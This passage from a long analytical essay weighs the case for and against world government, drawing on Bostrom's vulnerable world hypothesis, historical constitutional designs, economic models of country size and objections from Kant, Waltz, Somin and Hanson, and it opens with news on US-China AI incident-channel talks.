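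Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and they would probably need technical staff. He also thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, since a warning may reveal what the sender's systems can do. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks and told VOA that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

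As of 17 November, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Until they settle this, the channel is only a promise to communicate. By Keohane's standards, it lacks most of what makes an international body useful, such as a common source of information and rules for judging each side's conduct.

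Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen two days later. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but the article mentions no new agreement on AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the two leaders agreed on minimum safety rules, but without a published text, that claim deserves little weight.

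The wider relationship may limit how far the talks can go. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes fresh friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. Those restrictions are meant to keep China behind, and an inspectorate would have to ask both countries to let it count and track the same chips. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September agreements may already be close to the most the two countries can manage. As VOA reports, he says China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still sees some value in the talks, because they could help both governments understand the risks and build a little confidence in each other.

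## The case for a world government, and the designs proposed

International inspectors can enter a laboratory or a data centre only if the government there lets them in. A world government could enter without permission, ban a dangerous experiment, send police to enforce the ban, and try anyone who broke it, even a head of state. The earliest supporters of world government wanted it mainly to end war. Others have since argued that people in poor countries will never get fair treatment without it, or that new technology will make it necessary for survival.

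### A judge above the rulers

Early in the fourteenth century, Dante argued that two rulers of equal rank will sometimes quarrel, and since neither has the authority to settle the dispute, they need a third party with power over both. If the third party has an equal too, those two may quarrel in turn, so the chain has to end with one supreme judge, whom Dante called the Monarch or Emperor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) quotes another argument from his *Banquet*, that a ruler who possessed everything would want nothing more and would keep the lesser kings content within their borders. This is less convincing than the argument about judges, which requires only that both sides have to obey, because someone who owned the whole Earth might still want people to worship him.

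Present arrangements do not ensure that states obey. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between two states only if both accept its jurisdiction, and it has no police to enforce its judgments.

Thomas Hobbes thought individuals needed a sovereign to protect them from one another, but he did not think states did. He reasoned that even governments on bad terms with their neighbours could protect their subjects' work and trade, so life among many states was less miserable than life without any state. Nuclear weapons weaken this argument. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in the 1990s that they leave states as vulnerable as individuals are in Hobbes's state of nature, because no government can now protect its cities from a determined enemy.

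Albert Einstein supported a world government before the atomic bomb existed, and he campaigned for one much harder afterwards. In 1946 he called for a government that could settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision, under a constitution that governments and nations had approved. This government alone would control offensive weapons. Bertrand Russell argued the same year that only an international government with a monopoly of serious weapons could permanently prevent great wars. He wanted the Western powers to press the Soviet Union to join, even at some risk of war. The idea also had support in the US Congress, where 111 members of the House co-sponsored a 1949 resolution to make a world federation a fundamental aim of American foreign policy.

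The World Government Research Network's *New and Notable Publications*, an annotated reading list, names Campbell Craig as probably the firmest defender of this position today. Craig, a scholar of international relations, argues that nuclear deterrence must eventually fail. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is about 37 per cent, and for three centuries about 5 per cent. But the conclusion depends on the risk not continually falling. If it began at 1 per cent and fell by a fiftieth each year, the chance of never having a nuclear war would be about 60 per cent. Craig therefore needs a reason to think that rival states can't keep making deterrence safer.

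Scholars disagree about how large the risk of nuclear war has been. In the notes to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom reports that President Kennedy believed the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. One estimate based on near misses gives the superpowers a less than even chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the probability was always very low.

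### Justice and democracy across borders

In *Global Democracy* (2008), the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argued for a sovereign world government elected by the world's people. He thought it necessary for global justice and protecting the environment as well as for peace. Treaties may be least able to achieve justice, because governments sign a treaty when each expects to gain from it. A treaty against nuclear war could benefit every country. But if justice required rich countries to give 2 per cent of their income to poor ones every year, the rich countries would be worse off, and their governments would never sign if they were purely self-interested, however good the inspectors were. A world government could collect the money as a tax, as national governments do to move money from rich regions to poor ones.

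The political scientist Luis Cabrera has argued since 2004 that securing individual rights everywhere will probably require something like a world government. Many philosophers accept that every person matters equally, wherever they live. Cabrera argues that rights mean little without institutions able to enforce them, and that people cannot rely on a government that abuses them to enforce those rights.

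Critics find this arrogant, since people in different countries disagree about which rights exist. Cabrera replied in *The Humble Cosmopolitan* (2020). For the book, he interviewed Indian Dalits, members of castes once called untouchable, who were using United Nations bodies to press their government to act against caste discrimination. He also interviewed their opponents in the governing party, who mostly saw them as disloyal. He thinks democratic global institutions would be the humbler arrangement, because they would let anyone challenge what a state did. The Dalits' case supports him to some extent, since Indians themselves asked for outside help. But it doesn't show that they needed a world government, because they were already using the weak bodies that exist.

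Supporters of global democracy disagree about how much government it requires. The political scientist Eva Erman thinks it would need a law-making body above states, and perhaps courts, but not necessarily an executive. Yael Tamir, a political theorist and former Israeli minister, would give the centre little power and leave each decision to the lowest level that could handle it. She thinks this would reduce the danger of tyranny and could give national minorities more autonomy than they have now.

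Koenig-Archibugi has defended the idea more recently in an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas. He observes that nearly everyone in the debate rejects a world state, even philosophers such as Martha Nussbaum and Jürgen Habermas, who think people have serious duties to foreigners. He argues that a world government may be more desirable and more plausible than they suppose, given continuing wars and cross-border problems such as climate change, and that it need not become a tyranny.

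These arguments don't show that a world government would look after people in the far future, because a world electorate could make itself more comfortable in ways that leave them worse off. A world government might still serve them better, without aiming to, if it spent less on preparing for war.

### Drawing from the urn

Bostrom argues only from danger. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed blessings or do moderate harm. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck.

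Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. If it had needed only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. The government might have closed every physics department, but the students would have wondered why until some of them worked it out. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version, the authorities confiscate glass and shoot people for possessing it, and many cities are lost.

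Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States can't watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime before it happens. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other, especially where their security is at stake. And people have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

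Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output that lasts over a decade. With eight billion people alive, 15 per cent would be 1.2 billion deaths, though this would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. He sets the threshold there because he thinks even people who dislike surveillance or world government would accept them to prevent something that terrible. He mentions, but doesn't pursue, a stricter version of the hypothesis, which someone who cares mainly about the far future would need.

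He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that people in the apocalyptic residual bring it about | "Easy nukes" | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | "Safe first strike": a nuclear power that attacks first escapes retaliation | Global governance |
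| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up | "Worse global warming": a rise of 15 or 20°C | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | A technology that everyone thought worth using has a hidden danger | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter | Better assessment of risks |

Type 0 gives the least support to world government. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Scientists working for a world government could make the same kind of mistake. They might spend more time on their calculations if no rival was about to overtake them, but Bostrom counts accidents caused by such races as Type 2a rather than Type 0.

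### Why policing and global governance?

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing human motives, making policing extremely effective and establishing effective global governance.

Stopping all invention would be almost impossible, and it would itself be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would never develop further. It makes more sense to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For example, a better way of detecting outbreaks should come before cheap machines for making DNA. But delay is only a temporary answer if destruction remains easier than defence.

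Changing motives would help less than one might expect. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual (the potential attackers) would cut the risk of a Type 1 disaster by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a disaster would require. Suppose the number required could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of potential attackers would then make a difference only if the number required fell between the old total and the new one, which has about a 5 per cent chance of happening.

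That leaves policing and governance. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would mean at least 8,000 people today. If each of them tried to destroy a city and police stopped 99 per cent, the world would still lose 80 cities. If a single success could kill everyone, stopping even 99.9 per cent would not be enough, because eight would still succeed. Ordinary policing relies mostly on punishing people afterwards, which doesn't deter someone who doesn't mind dying.

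He illustrates what might be enough with the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device round the neck with cameras and microphones. AI systems interpret the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. If this cost $140 a person each year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of global output.

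National surveillance would not be enough. If one country refused to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, a terrorist could make a virus there and kill people everywhere. States themselves can also be the danger. A government that could track every enemy submarine might be tempted to strike first, and better control over its own citizens would not prevent that. Such control might even make wars worse, as efficient taxation and conscription did in the past. Only an authority able to restrain governments could deal with these cases reliably.

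Bostrom doubts there would be time to act if states waited until a black ball appeared. Governments have known about the danger of nuclear war for decades and have achieved only limited disarmament. An article in a scientific journal might lead within days to a blog post explaining how anybody could cause mass destruction, while the Panopticon would take years to build. States could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he accepts that even a dormant system might make oppression more likely.

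### How conditional the conclusion is

Bostrom regards the hypothesis that the world is vulnerable as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He offers a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning a reason in their favour that others may outweigh. He says almost nothing about the risks of these powers, because he thinks people already know them well, and he gives no overall verdict.

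The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Suppose the new powers would provide protection worth 100 in a vulnerable world and nothing in any other, but would do harm worth 10 in either case. At a probability of 20 per cent, the expected benefit would be 20, which would justify the powers, but at 5 per cent it would be only 5, which is less than the harm.

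The conclusion is also about general protection against whatever dangerous invention comes along. Limited measures can deal with particular dangers. For example, a few closely supervised companies could supply DNA to laboratories, so that nobody needed their own DNA synthesis machine. Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to begin with steps like that.

The global authority Bostrom describes would need to prevent wars between great powers and control the most dangerous technologies, but it could leave nearly everything else to states. He does not say that it has to be a world government, and many quite different world orders might be able to do both. Strong multilateral institutions might be enough. As far as the hypothesis is concerned, so might one superpower that could impose its will in an emergency.

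### A libertarian's version

The philosopher Michael Huemer did not think there were any very strong arguments against libertarianism until he came up with one, which he presents in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020). He starts from the view that political freedom has so far been almost entirely good. He thinks freer societies have more crime, but criminals could do only limited damage, so freedom was worth the extra crime.

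Huemer expects technology to change that. New inventions usually let people do more at lower cost, for bad purposes as well as good. If the trend continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily, and he says humanity would then last about a day. He assumes only that people differ, not that they are wicked. If one person in a billion wanted to end the world, there would be eight such people.

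He argues that even a small chance of this matters because so many people could live in the future. He estimates the expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk of extinction at 100 million lives.

Huemer then looks for a remedy that a libertarian could accept. Governments could control only the most dangerous technologies, but they may not know in advance which those are. Defences have the same problem, and he thinks attack is usually cheaper than defence. The remaining option is to monitor everyone closely, including government officials. He leaves a space on his list for a better answer and asks readers to fill it in.

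One reader suggested making manufacturers liable for what customers do with dangerous products, which would give them a strong reason to investigate buyers. Liability might delay a disaster, but it would work badly once people could make the weapon from ordinary materials. Another reader pointed out that states have been by far the most effective tool for small groups who wanted to destroy whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but replied that this doesn't reduce the danger from individuals.

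The claim about defence is probably the easiest to doubt. Attacking with missiles may be cheaper than defending against them, but clean air protects people from many viruses at once, including ones nobody has designed yet. Huemer doesn't call for a world government, but his argument leads towards one because monitoring would have to cover every country. Otherwise, an individual in the freest country could still kill everyone else.

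### Designs for a world government

*Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) proposed a federal republic with broad powers. Robert Hutchins, chancellor of the University of Chicago, and his committee of scholars worked on the draft for nearly two years after the war. In *World Peace through World Law* (1958), the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed only enough government to abolish war, a plan Baratta calls minimalist in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*. Other designs would give the United Nations a parliament or change how governments vote there, and Deudney's would mainly keep nuclear weapons under control.

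| Design | Who votes | What the centre may do | Who holds force | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago draft | People everywhere elect a convention, which elects a president and council | Keep the peace, tax, issue money, regulate trade | A Chamber of Guardians; states keep small militias | A list of rights, a supreme court, powers reserved to states |
| Clark and Sohn | People everywhere elect the General Assembly | Disarm states and settle disputes that threaten peace | A World Peace Force | A charter that confines it to peace, unless members amend it |
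| UN parliamentary assembly | Members of national parliaments, and perhaps later the public | Give advice, at least at first | States, as now | It cannot bind anyone |
| Schwartzberg's General Assembly | Governments, with weighted votes | Make some binding decisions | States, as now | Decisions need two kinds of majority |
| Deudney's union | Member states | Restrain the most extreme threats to security | States, under mutual restraints | A very narrow purpose and no ruler at the top |

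The Chicago draft gives one delegate to every million people. Today's population would elect roughly 8,200 delegates, who would meet for thirty days every three years. They would choose a Council of 99 to make laws, with nine members from each of nine regions and eighteen from anywhere. A region comprising China, Korea and Japan would be guaranteed the same number of seats as one built around the United States. The laws would apply directly to individuals as well as to states. The draft also makes earth, water, air and energy the common property of humankind. It gives everyone a duty to serve "those to come" as well as the living, but gives nobody in the government the job of representing future people.

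Six Council members and the president would form the Chamber of Guardians, which would control the armed forces. Serving officers could not join, and no region could supply more than two of the seven. The president would serve a single six-year term. The runner-up in a separate election would become the Tribune of the People and defend minorities in court. Changing the constitution would require two-thirds majorities in the Council, the high court and the convention.

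These are serious safeguards, but the president would also be chief justice and appoint the other judges, although the Council could object. In an emergency, the government could suspend freedom of speech and travel for six months and renew the suspension any number of times. Each renewal would need two-thirds of both the Council and the high court, so 34 of the 99 Council members could block it. The draft describes the republic as "indivisible and one" and includes no way to leave.

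Clark and Sohn proposed amending the UN Charter. Countries would be grouped into broad bands by population, with more populous bands electing more members of the General Assembly per country and the four largest countries electing equal numbers. An Executive Council would replace the Security Council, and no country would have a veto. After a preparatory period, states would disarm in stages over ten years until only the World Peace Force had weapons. Cheating would become more rewarding as disarmament progressed, because ten hidden warheads would hardly matter while a rival had 5,000 but could be decisive once it had none.

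States would still have disputes after disarming, so the plan also includes a judge like the one Dante proposed. A World Equity Tribunal of fifteen people would recommend solutions to political disputes that ordinary courts can't settle. A recommendation would become binding if four-fifths of the Assembly approved it, and the Peace Force could enforce it as a last resort. According to Baratta, the plan contributed to a movement for complete disarmament that led the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on a framework in 1961, though neither carried it out.

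Most current proposals are more modest. Campaigners for a UN parliamentary assembly usually want it to begin with members of national parliaments advising the General Assembly, and to be directly elected later. *General Assembly Reforms to Strengthen Its Effectiveness* proposes gradually introducing direct elections to the General Assembly itself. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century* goes further, proposing that the Assembly have some power to make laws that bind states directly, mainly on security and the global environment. A revised Charter would list these powers and leave the rest with states. The version in Transcend Media Service's *The Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century* also includes a second chamber.

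Tuvalu and India each have one vote in the UN General Assembly. The geographer Joseph Schwartzberg proposed weighting each country's vote by the average of three figures: its share of the world's population, its share of contributions to the UN, and an equal share for every member. With 193 members, the equal share is about 0.52 per cent, so a tiny country that paid almost nothing would have 0.17 per cent of the votes. A country with 18 per cent of the population and 1 per cent of contributions would have 6.5 per cent, while one with 4 per cent of the population and 22 per cent of contributions would have 8.8 per cent. Oughton's *Summary of Schwartzberg's Transforming the UN System* explains that a decision would be binding if two-thirds of the weighted votes supported it and the countries in favour contained most of the world's people. This would stop a few rich countries from controlling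 the Assembly, but rich countries would still get extra votes for their larger contributions.

Deudney wants to avoid both anarchy between states and a ruler above them. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he proposed a "mutual restraint union" that would deal only with the most extreme threats to security. He has since rejected a world state as impractical, and hopes instead for arrangements through which states restrain one another. In this spirit, rival powers might store their warheads away from their missiles, with inspectors from each side at the other's stores. This would prevent either side from launching a surprise attack within minutes, without requiring them to trust a global army. Such an arrangement would not be a state under Weber's definition, because nobody would have a monopoly on force.

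### Matching the designs to the arguments

Deudney's union would suit a world in which nuclear powers might strike first. It would do little to stop one person from releasing a virus, because its restraints would apply to governments. The courts Clark and Sohn proposed could try individuals, but their world government would probably need further powers to make every country monitor its laboratories.

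The Chicago republic would have authority over individuals from the start, but its constitution might forbid the constant surveillance of everybody that Bostrom thinks could be necessary. It bans laws that permit arbitrary searches, and the emergency clause does not suspend that ban. A government lawyer might argue that searching everybody all the time isn't arbitrary, but the constitution's drafters were plainly more worried about an oppressive state than about a lone attacker.

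Bostrom's authority would not need much of what Cabrera and Tännsjö want, such as taxing the rich, protecting minorities or holding elections. Judged by his hypothesis alone, a global police force run by one superpower might be enough, while a democratic world government that spent generously on the poor but respected everyone's privacy might not. Someone who finds several of the arguments persuasive therefore can't simply count them all in favour of the same government, because one designed to satisfy one argument might do very little for the others.

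## The case against a world government

Both supporters and opponents of world government quote Immanuel Kant. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that states without a common law, like people without one, can never feel safe from their neighbours. He thought reason required a world republic, a single state that would grow until it included all peoples. But states did not want one, so he settled for a league that would keep the peace without making laws for its members. He admitted that war could still break out at any time under a league.

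### Kant's two fears

Kant warned against a universal monarchy, in which one power absorbs all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies two fears in his account. One is that such a government would be a despotism from which nobody could escape, and the other is that laws lose their force as a government extends its range. Kant thought the despotism would come first, destroy whatever was good in people, and then collapse into anarchy. The two fears are therefore compatible, even though a government can hardly be all-powerful and powerless at the same time.

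A supporter can answer the first fear with an argument from Kant's own book. Kant held that even a nation of devils could run a decent state, provided they were intelligent, because a good constitution makes selfish people check one another. Perhaps a world constitution could do the same for selfish countries. But Kant also thought that the threat of attack from outside helps push people into accepting laws. The rulers of a world republic would face no such threat, and there would be no foreign government for their subjects to turn to.

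The second fear looks weaker than it did in the 1790s, when an order could take weeks to cross Europe. India now holds elections for a population of more than 1.4 billion, more than the whole world had in Kant's time. But fast communication doesn't make people in Lagos and Lima want the same laws, and economists have since developed that part of Kant's worry into a theory of how large countries should be.

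### A fight for the centre

Rousseau feared that creating a federation might take more violence than it would prevent. In 1979 the political scientist Kenneth Waltz worried about the violence afterwards. He argued that states would trust a central authority with their defence only if it could protect them from one another, so among strong and suspicious states it would have to be very strong. But the stronger it was, the more each state would want to control it and fear that a rival would. Waltz concluded that states expecting a world government would prepare for a world civil war.

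Suppose a group of countries would lose 2 per cent of its income if its rivals controlled the world government. Fighting a war that destroyed 10 per cent of its income and gave it an even chance of taking control would cost it 11 per cent on average, so war would be senseless. But if the rivals could take 40 per cent, the group would lose 30 per cent on average by fighting and would do better to fight.

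This suggests giving a world government little power, as Clark and Sohn tried to do by confining it to keeping the peace. Waltz's supporters can reply that whoever commands the only army in the world can ignore the charter's limits. Deudney's union avoids this problem by leaving the weapons with the states, so there is no world army to capture, but the union is also less able to stop a state that breaks the rules.

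Evidence from within countries is mixed. The American Civil War killed more Americans than any foreign war has, although the country had been under one constitution for over seventy years. But many large federations have changed their rulers peacefully for generations. An essay for Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, points out that predictions of tyranny or civil war rest on factual assumptions about politics, which philosophers can't settle by reflecting on freedom and community. Koenig-Archibugi, who thinks a world state need not become a tyranny, looks to social science for evidence in his book on a universal republic. However, his evidence has to come from smaller political units, and unlike a world state, every government so far has had others outside it.

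### Nowhere else to go

Many opponents of world government are nationalists, but the legal scholar Ilya Somin supports free trade and a strong presumption in favour of open borders. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he argues from these views that people should not want a world government, because they couldn't leave it.

Somin thinks "voting with your feet" is better in important ways than voting at the ballot box. One vote almost never decides an election, so most people sensibly spend little time learning about policy. Someone who moves to another country is nearly certain to get a different government, so she has good reason to find out what it is like first. The possibility of leaving also helps people who stay, because governments compete for workers and investment. If a world government became corrupt or oppressive, nobody could leave, and there would be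 no other governments for it to copy or compete with.

Somin's example is a minimum tax of 15 per cent on multinational companies. About 140 governments have endorsed the idea, but he expects many of them not to pass the necessary laws. A world government could simply impose the tax, which he regards as a danger. A supporter of the tax could reply that a country that wants to tax companies at 25 per cent may be unable to, because they would move to a country that charges 5 per cent. Whether competition between governments protects people or prevents them from getting what they voted for depends a good deal on the policy.

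The loss of exit also matters less to people who have little of it now. A poor farmer without a visa can't choose between Canada and Australia. Somin concedes that a world government might remove barriers to migration, which would make it easier for people to choose between local governments on whatever matters it left to them. He doubts it would, since many governments restrict movement even inside their own borders, and he thinks states can open their borders without a world government. States have long had that option, but most have not taken it.

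He also expects voters to understand a world government even less than they understand their own. American voters often don't know which party controls the legislature, and they would have to judge policies for Africa and China as well. The size of the electorate is a weaker part of this argument, because someone who votes for the sake of others would have about as much reason to study the issues as before. If an electorate is 25 times as large, each vote is perhaps 25 times less likely to decide the result, but the result affects 25 times as many people. The difficulty of judging policies for distant places is a stronger objection, because Americans can at least see whether their own roads and hospitals are getting worse. Voters would have less to learn if a world government handled only a few subjects.

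Somin accepts that a federal constitution might limit a world government to a few subjects, but he is only moderately hopeful. In the United States, Canada and Australia, central governments have gained power over time, especially in crises. A crisis might also bring down democracy. If a democratic world government had a 1 per cent chance of turning into a dictatorship each year, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a century. (Somin gives 37 per cent, which is the chance that it would remain a democracy.) Like Craig's calculation about nuclear war, this assumes that the yearly risk never falls. Somin thinks the risk might start higher than 1 per cent, because most of the world's people have lived in a democracy only briefly or not at all.

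States now hesitate to use nuclear weapons partly because another state might retaliate. A world dictatorship with the only nuclear weapons could destroy a rebellious city without fearing retaliation. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2005) called moving towards world government the great political danger for anyone who fears lasting totalitarianism. Somin puts the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two well below 50 per cent, even if a world government is established, but thinks it would be bad enough that the possibility should count heavily.

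### How many countries should there be?

The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore studied a less dramatic drawback of large states in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). They treated a country's size as a trade-off. A larger country spreads the cost of government over more taxpayers, but its people differ more, so more of them live under policies they dislike.

A simplified version of their model shows how this works. Imagine everyone in the world standing along a line one unit long, arranged by what they want from government, and divide the line into *N* equal countries. Each government adopts the policies preferred by the person in the middle of its stretch. The people at the edges are then 1/(2*N*) away from their government's policies, and the average person is 1/(4*N*) away. Let *k* be the cost of running one government, as a share for each person in the world, and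 let *a* be the cost of living one full unit away from the policies one wants. The average cost per person is

*kN* + *a*/(4*N*).

Each additional country raises the first part and lowers the second. The total is lowest when *N* is half the square root of *a*/*k*. The table uses *a* = 16.

| Number of countries | Average cost if *k* = 1 | Average cost if *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
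| 3 | 4.33 | 13.33 |
| 4 | 5 | 17 |

In the model, two countries are better than one when governments are cheap, but a single world state is best when each government costs four times as much, even if people disagree just as much. The model is therefore not a general argument against world government, and nobody has measured *a* and *k* for the whole world.

Alesina and Spolaore also argued that people left to themselves usually form too many countries. With two countries and *k* = 1, someone at the edge of one of them bears a cost of 2 + 4 = 6. With three countries, the cost at the edge would be only 5.67, so people there would prefer three, although this would raise the world's average cost from 4 to 4.33. In the 1995 draft of *On the Number and Size of Nations*, they note that suitable redistribution could prevent this, for instance by taxing people near the edge less. They also expect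 democracy to lead to secessions, presumably because dictators find it easier to ignore people who are unhappy with the capital. A democratic world government might therefore have to pay its most dissatisfied regions to stay.

The simplified version leaves out trade. If countries tax or block imports, a company in a small country has few customers. With free trade it can sell everywhere, so the country can stay small without becoming poor. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg tested this idea in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration* and found that the economic benefits of size depend on how open a country is to trade. An opponent of world government can use this result to argue that people can have a world market without a world state. But trade doesn't always lead to smaller countries. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016) report in *Globalization and Political Structure* that the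 number of countries fell from 125 to 54 during the first great expansion of world trade, between 1830 and 1914, and has risen during the second, since 1950.

The simplified version also leaves out the harm that countries do to one another through wars, pandemics and damage to the shared atmosphere, which is a bigger omission for anyone worried about the far future. Suppose each additional country added 3 to everyone's costs by making such harm more likely. This would have the same effect on the best number of countries as raising *k* from 1 to 4, reducing it from two to one.

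The model also assumes that one government decides everything for the people under it. If a world government left schools, policing and family law to its regions, as Tamir proposes, it would matter less that some people's preferences were far from the central government's. With *a* = 4 and *k* = 1, one country would again be best, although the regional governments would cost something too. The model also doesn't allow for a government that stops caring what its people want, which is what worries Somin most.

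### Would a world electorate disagree more?

*Could Global Democracy Satisfy Diverse Policy Values?* (Hale and Koenig-Archibugi, 2019) used opinion polls covering 86 per cent of the world's population to examine two concerns about global democracy. One was that it would leave more people dissatisfied with decisions than democracy within each country does. The other was that it would create more persistent minorities, meaning groups that lose the vote on most of the issues they care about.

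In a simple example, two countries of equal size face a yes-or-no question. In the first, 70 per cent of people want yes, and in the second, 40 per cent do. If each country decides for itself, the first chooses yes and the second no, which leaves 35 per cent of all the people dissatisfied. In a joint vote, yes wins with 55 per cent, and 45 per cent are dissatisfied. On questions like this, a joint vote can never reduce the total number of dissatisfied people, because each country was already giving its own majority what it wanted. The size of any increase is therefore what matters. If the figures were 70 and 60 per cent, both countries would choose yes separately, and a joint vote would change nothing.

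Persistent minorities could become either more or less common. In the first example, the 40 per cent of the second country who favour yes lose at home but win in the joint vote. A religious minority that loses every national vote might likewise have plenty of allies abroad. But people in a small country who nearly all agree, and so get their way at home, might lose every world vote. The outcome depends on how much people disagree with their compatriots compared with how much they disagree with foreigners.

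Hale and Koenig-Archibugi concluded that the diversity of people's views was not a decisive objection to global democracy on either count. This is evidence against the assumption that the world is too varied to vote together. It is weaker evidence on whether people would accept the results. Losing a vote to one's neighbours may feel different from losing to a majority on another continent, even if the number of losers is the same. People also answer polls about general values without having to live with the policies that follow. The finding largely doesn't address Kant's first fear, despotism, since a government can become despotic even in a country where nearly everyone agrees.

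### A competent government without rivals

Hanson's objection applies even if a world government works well. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that weak government may be a big reason why past societies competed so much. Cultures with harmful habits lost out, and others copied the winners. More competent government would let a society function with less competition, so its harmful habits could last longer and get worse, a process Hanson calls cultural drift.

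Hanson has a personal reason to worry about world government, because he invented a form of government that he hopes would be far more competent than existing ones. Under "futarchy", people vote on goals that officials can measure, and betting markets predict which policies would best achieve them. Hanson thinks some places would use futarchy to pursue foolish goals more efficiently and decline faster, while others would use it well. He expects this variety to do good in the long run because the places that used it well would come to predominate, whereas if a single world government used it badly, there would be no other places to replace it.

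In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Robin Hanson imagines a world futarchy whose goals are to preserve itself and keep its residents happy. It might be very good at preventing rivals from arising, while birth rates fell and humanity shrank comfortably to extinction. He doesn't think existing forms of government could do this, because they seem less competent at larger scales and such a government probably wouldn't last long if it ruled the world. He concedes that a futarchy with a long-term goal that ruled out the collapse of civilisation might be just what humanity needs. His fear is therefore partly about who sets the goal, and people could presumably choose a better one than he imagines.

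Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* supports the value of rivalry partly with research on business, which finds that industries with many different firms keep innovating and that innovation falls sharply when very few firms dominate. Unlike firms, governments seldom go bankrupt, but they do copy one another. Hanson also thinks much of the variety among governments has already gone, because officials who deal with pandemics, finance and nuclear power belong to the same international circles and hesitate to depart from what other countries do. If so, keeping 193 separate states does not guarantee a wide range of policies, and a world government that let its regions try different ones might allow more variety than there is now.

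The value of variety depends heavily on whether a failed experiment harms anyone else. Suppose ten countries each try their own way of improving schools, and each has a 30 per cent chance of finding a much better one. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 97 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a single world policy, and the other countries can then copy it. But if each of the ten has a 1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic that kills people everywhere, the chance that at least one of them will is nearly 10 per cent. A world government might therefore sensibly let countries run their own schools but forbid some of their laboratory work.

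Hanson calls a culture adaptive if it survives and spreads, but such a culture isn't necessarily good. The early farmers Assadi describes had an adaptive culture in this sense, despite their poor diets. Someone who fears an evolutionary future may see less cultural evolution as one of the main attractions of a world government, as long as people can correct the government's mistakes.

### From Alanya to rival states

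Opponents of world government still need a way to deal with problems that cross borders. Many favour a polycentric order, in which a river commission, a city and a trade body, for example, can all have power over the same factory with none in charge of the others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected many cases of people managing shared resources in a similar way. The fishers of Alanya are among her best known.

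Before the scheme, the hundred or so fishers had fought over the best spots. They worked out the rules over roughly a decade of trial and error. The boats changed spots daily, moving east from September to January and west from January to May, so they all had the same chance at the migrating fish. Checking took almost no effort. If a good spot was worth 10 a day and a poor one 2, a cheat could gain 8 by taking the good one, but the fisher whose turn it was would arrive that morning and find him there.

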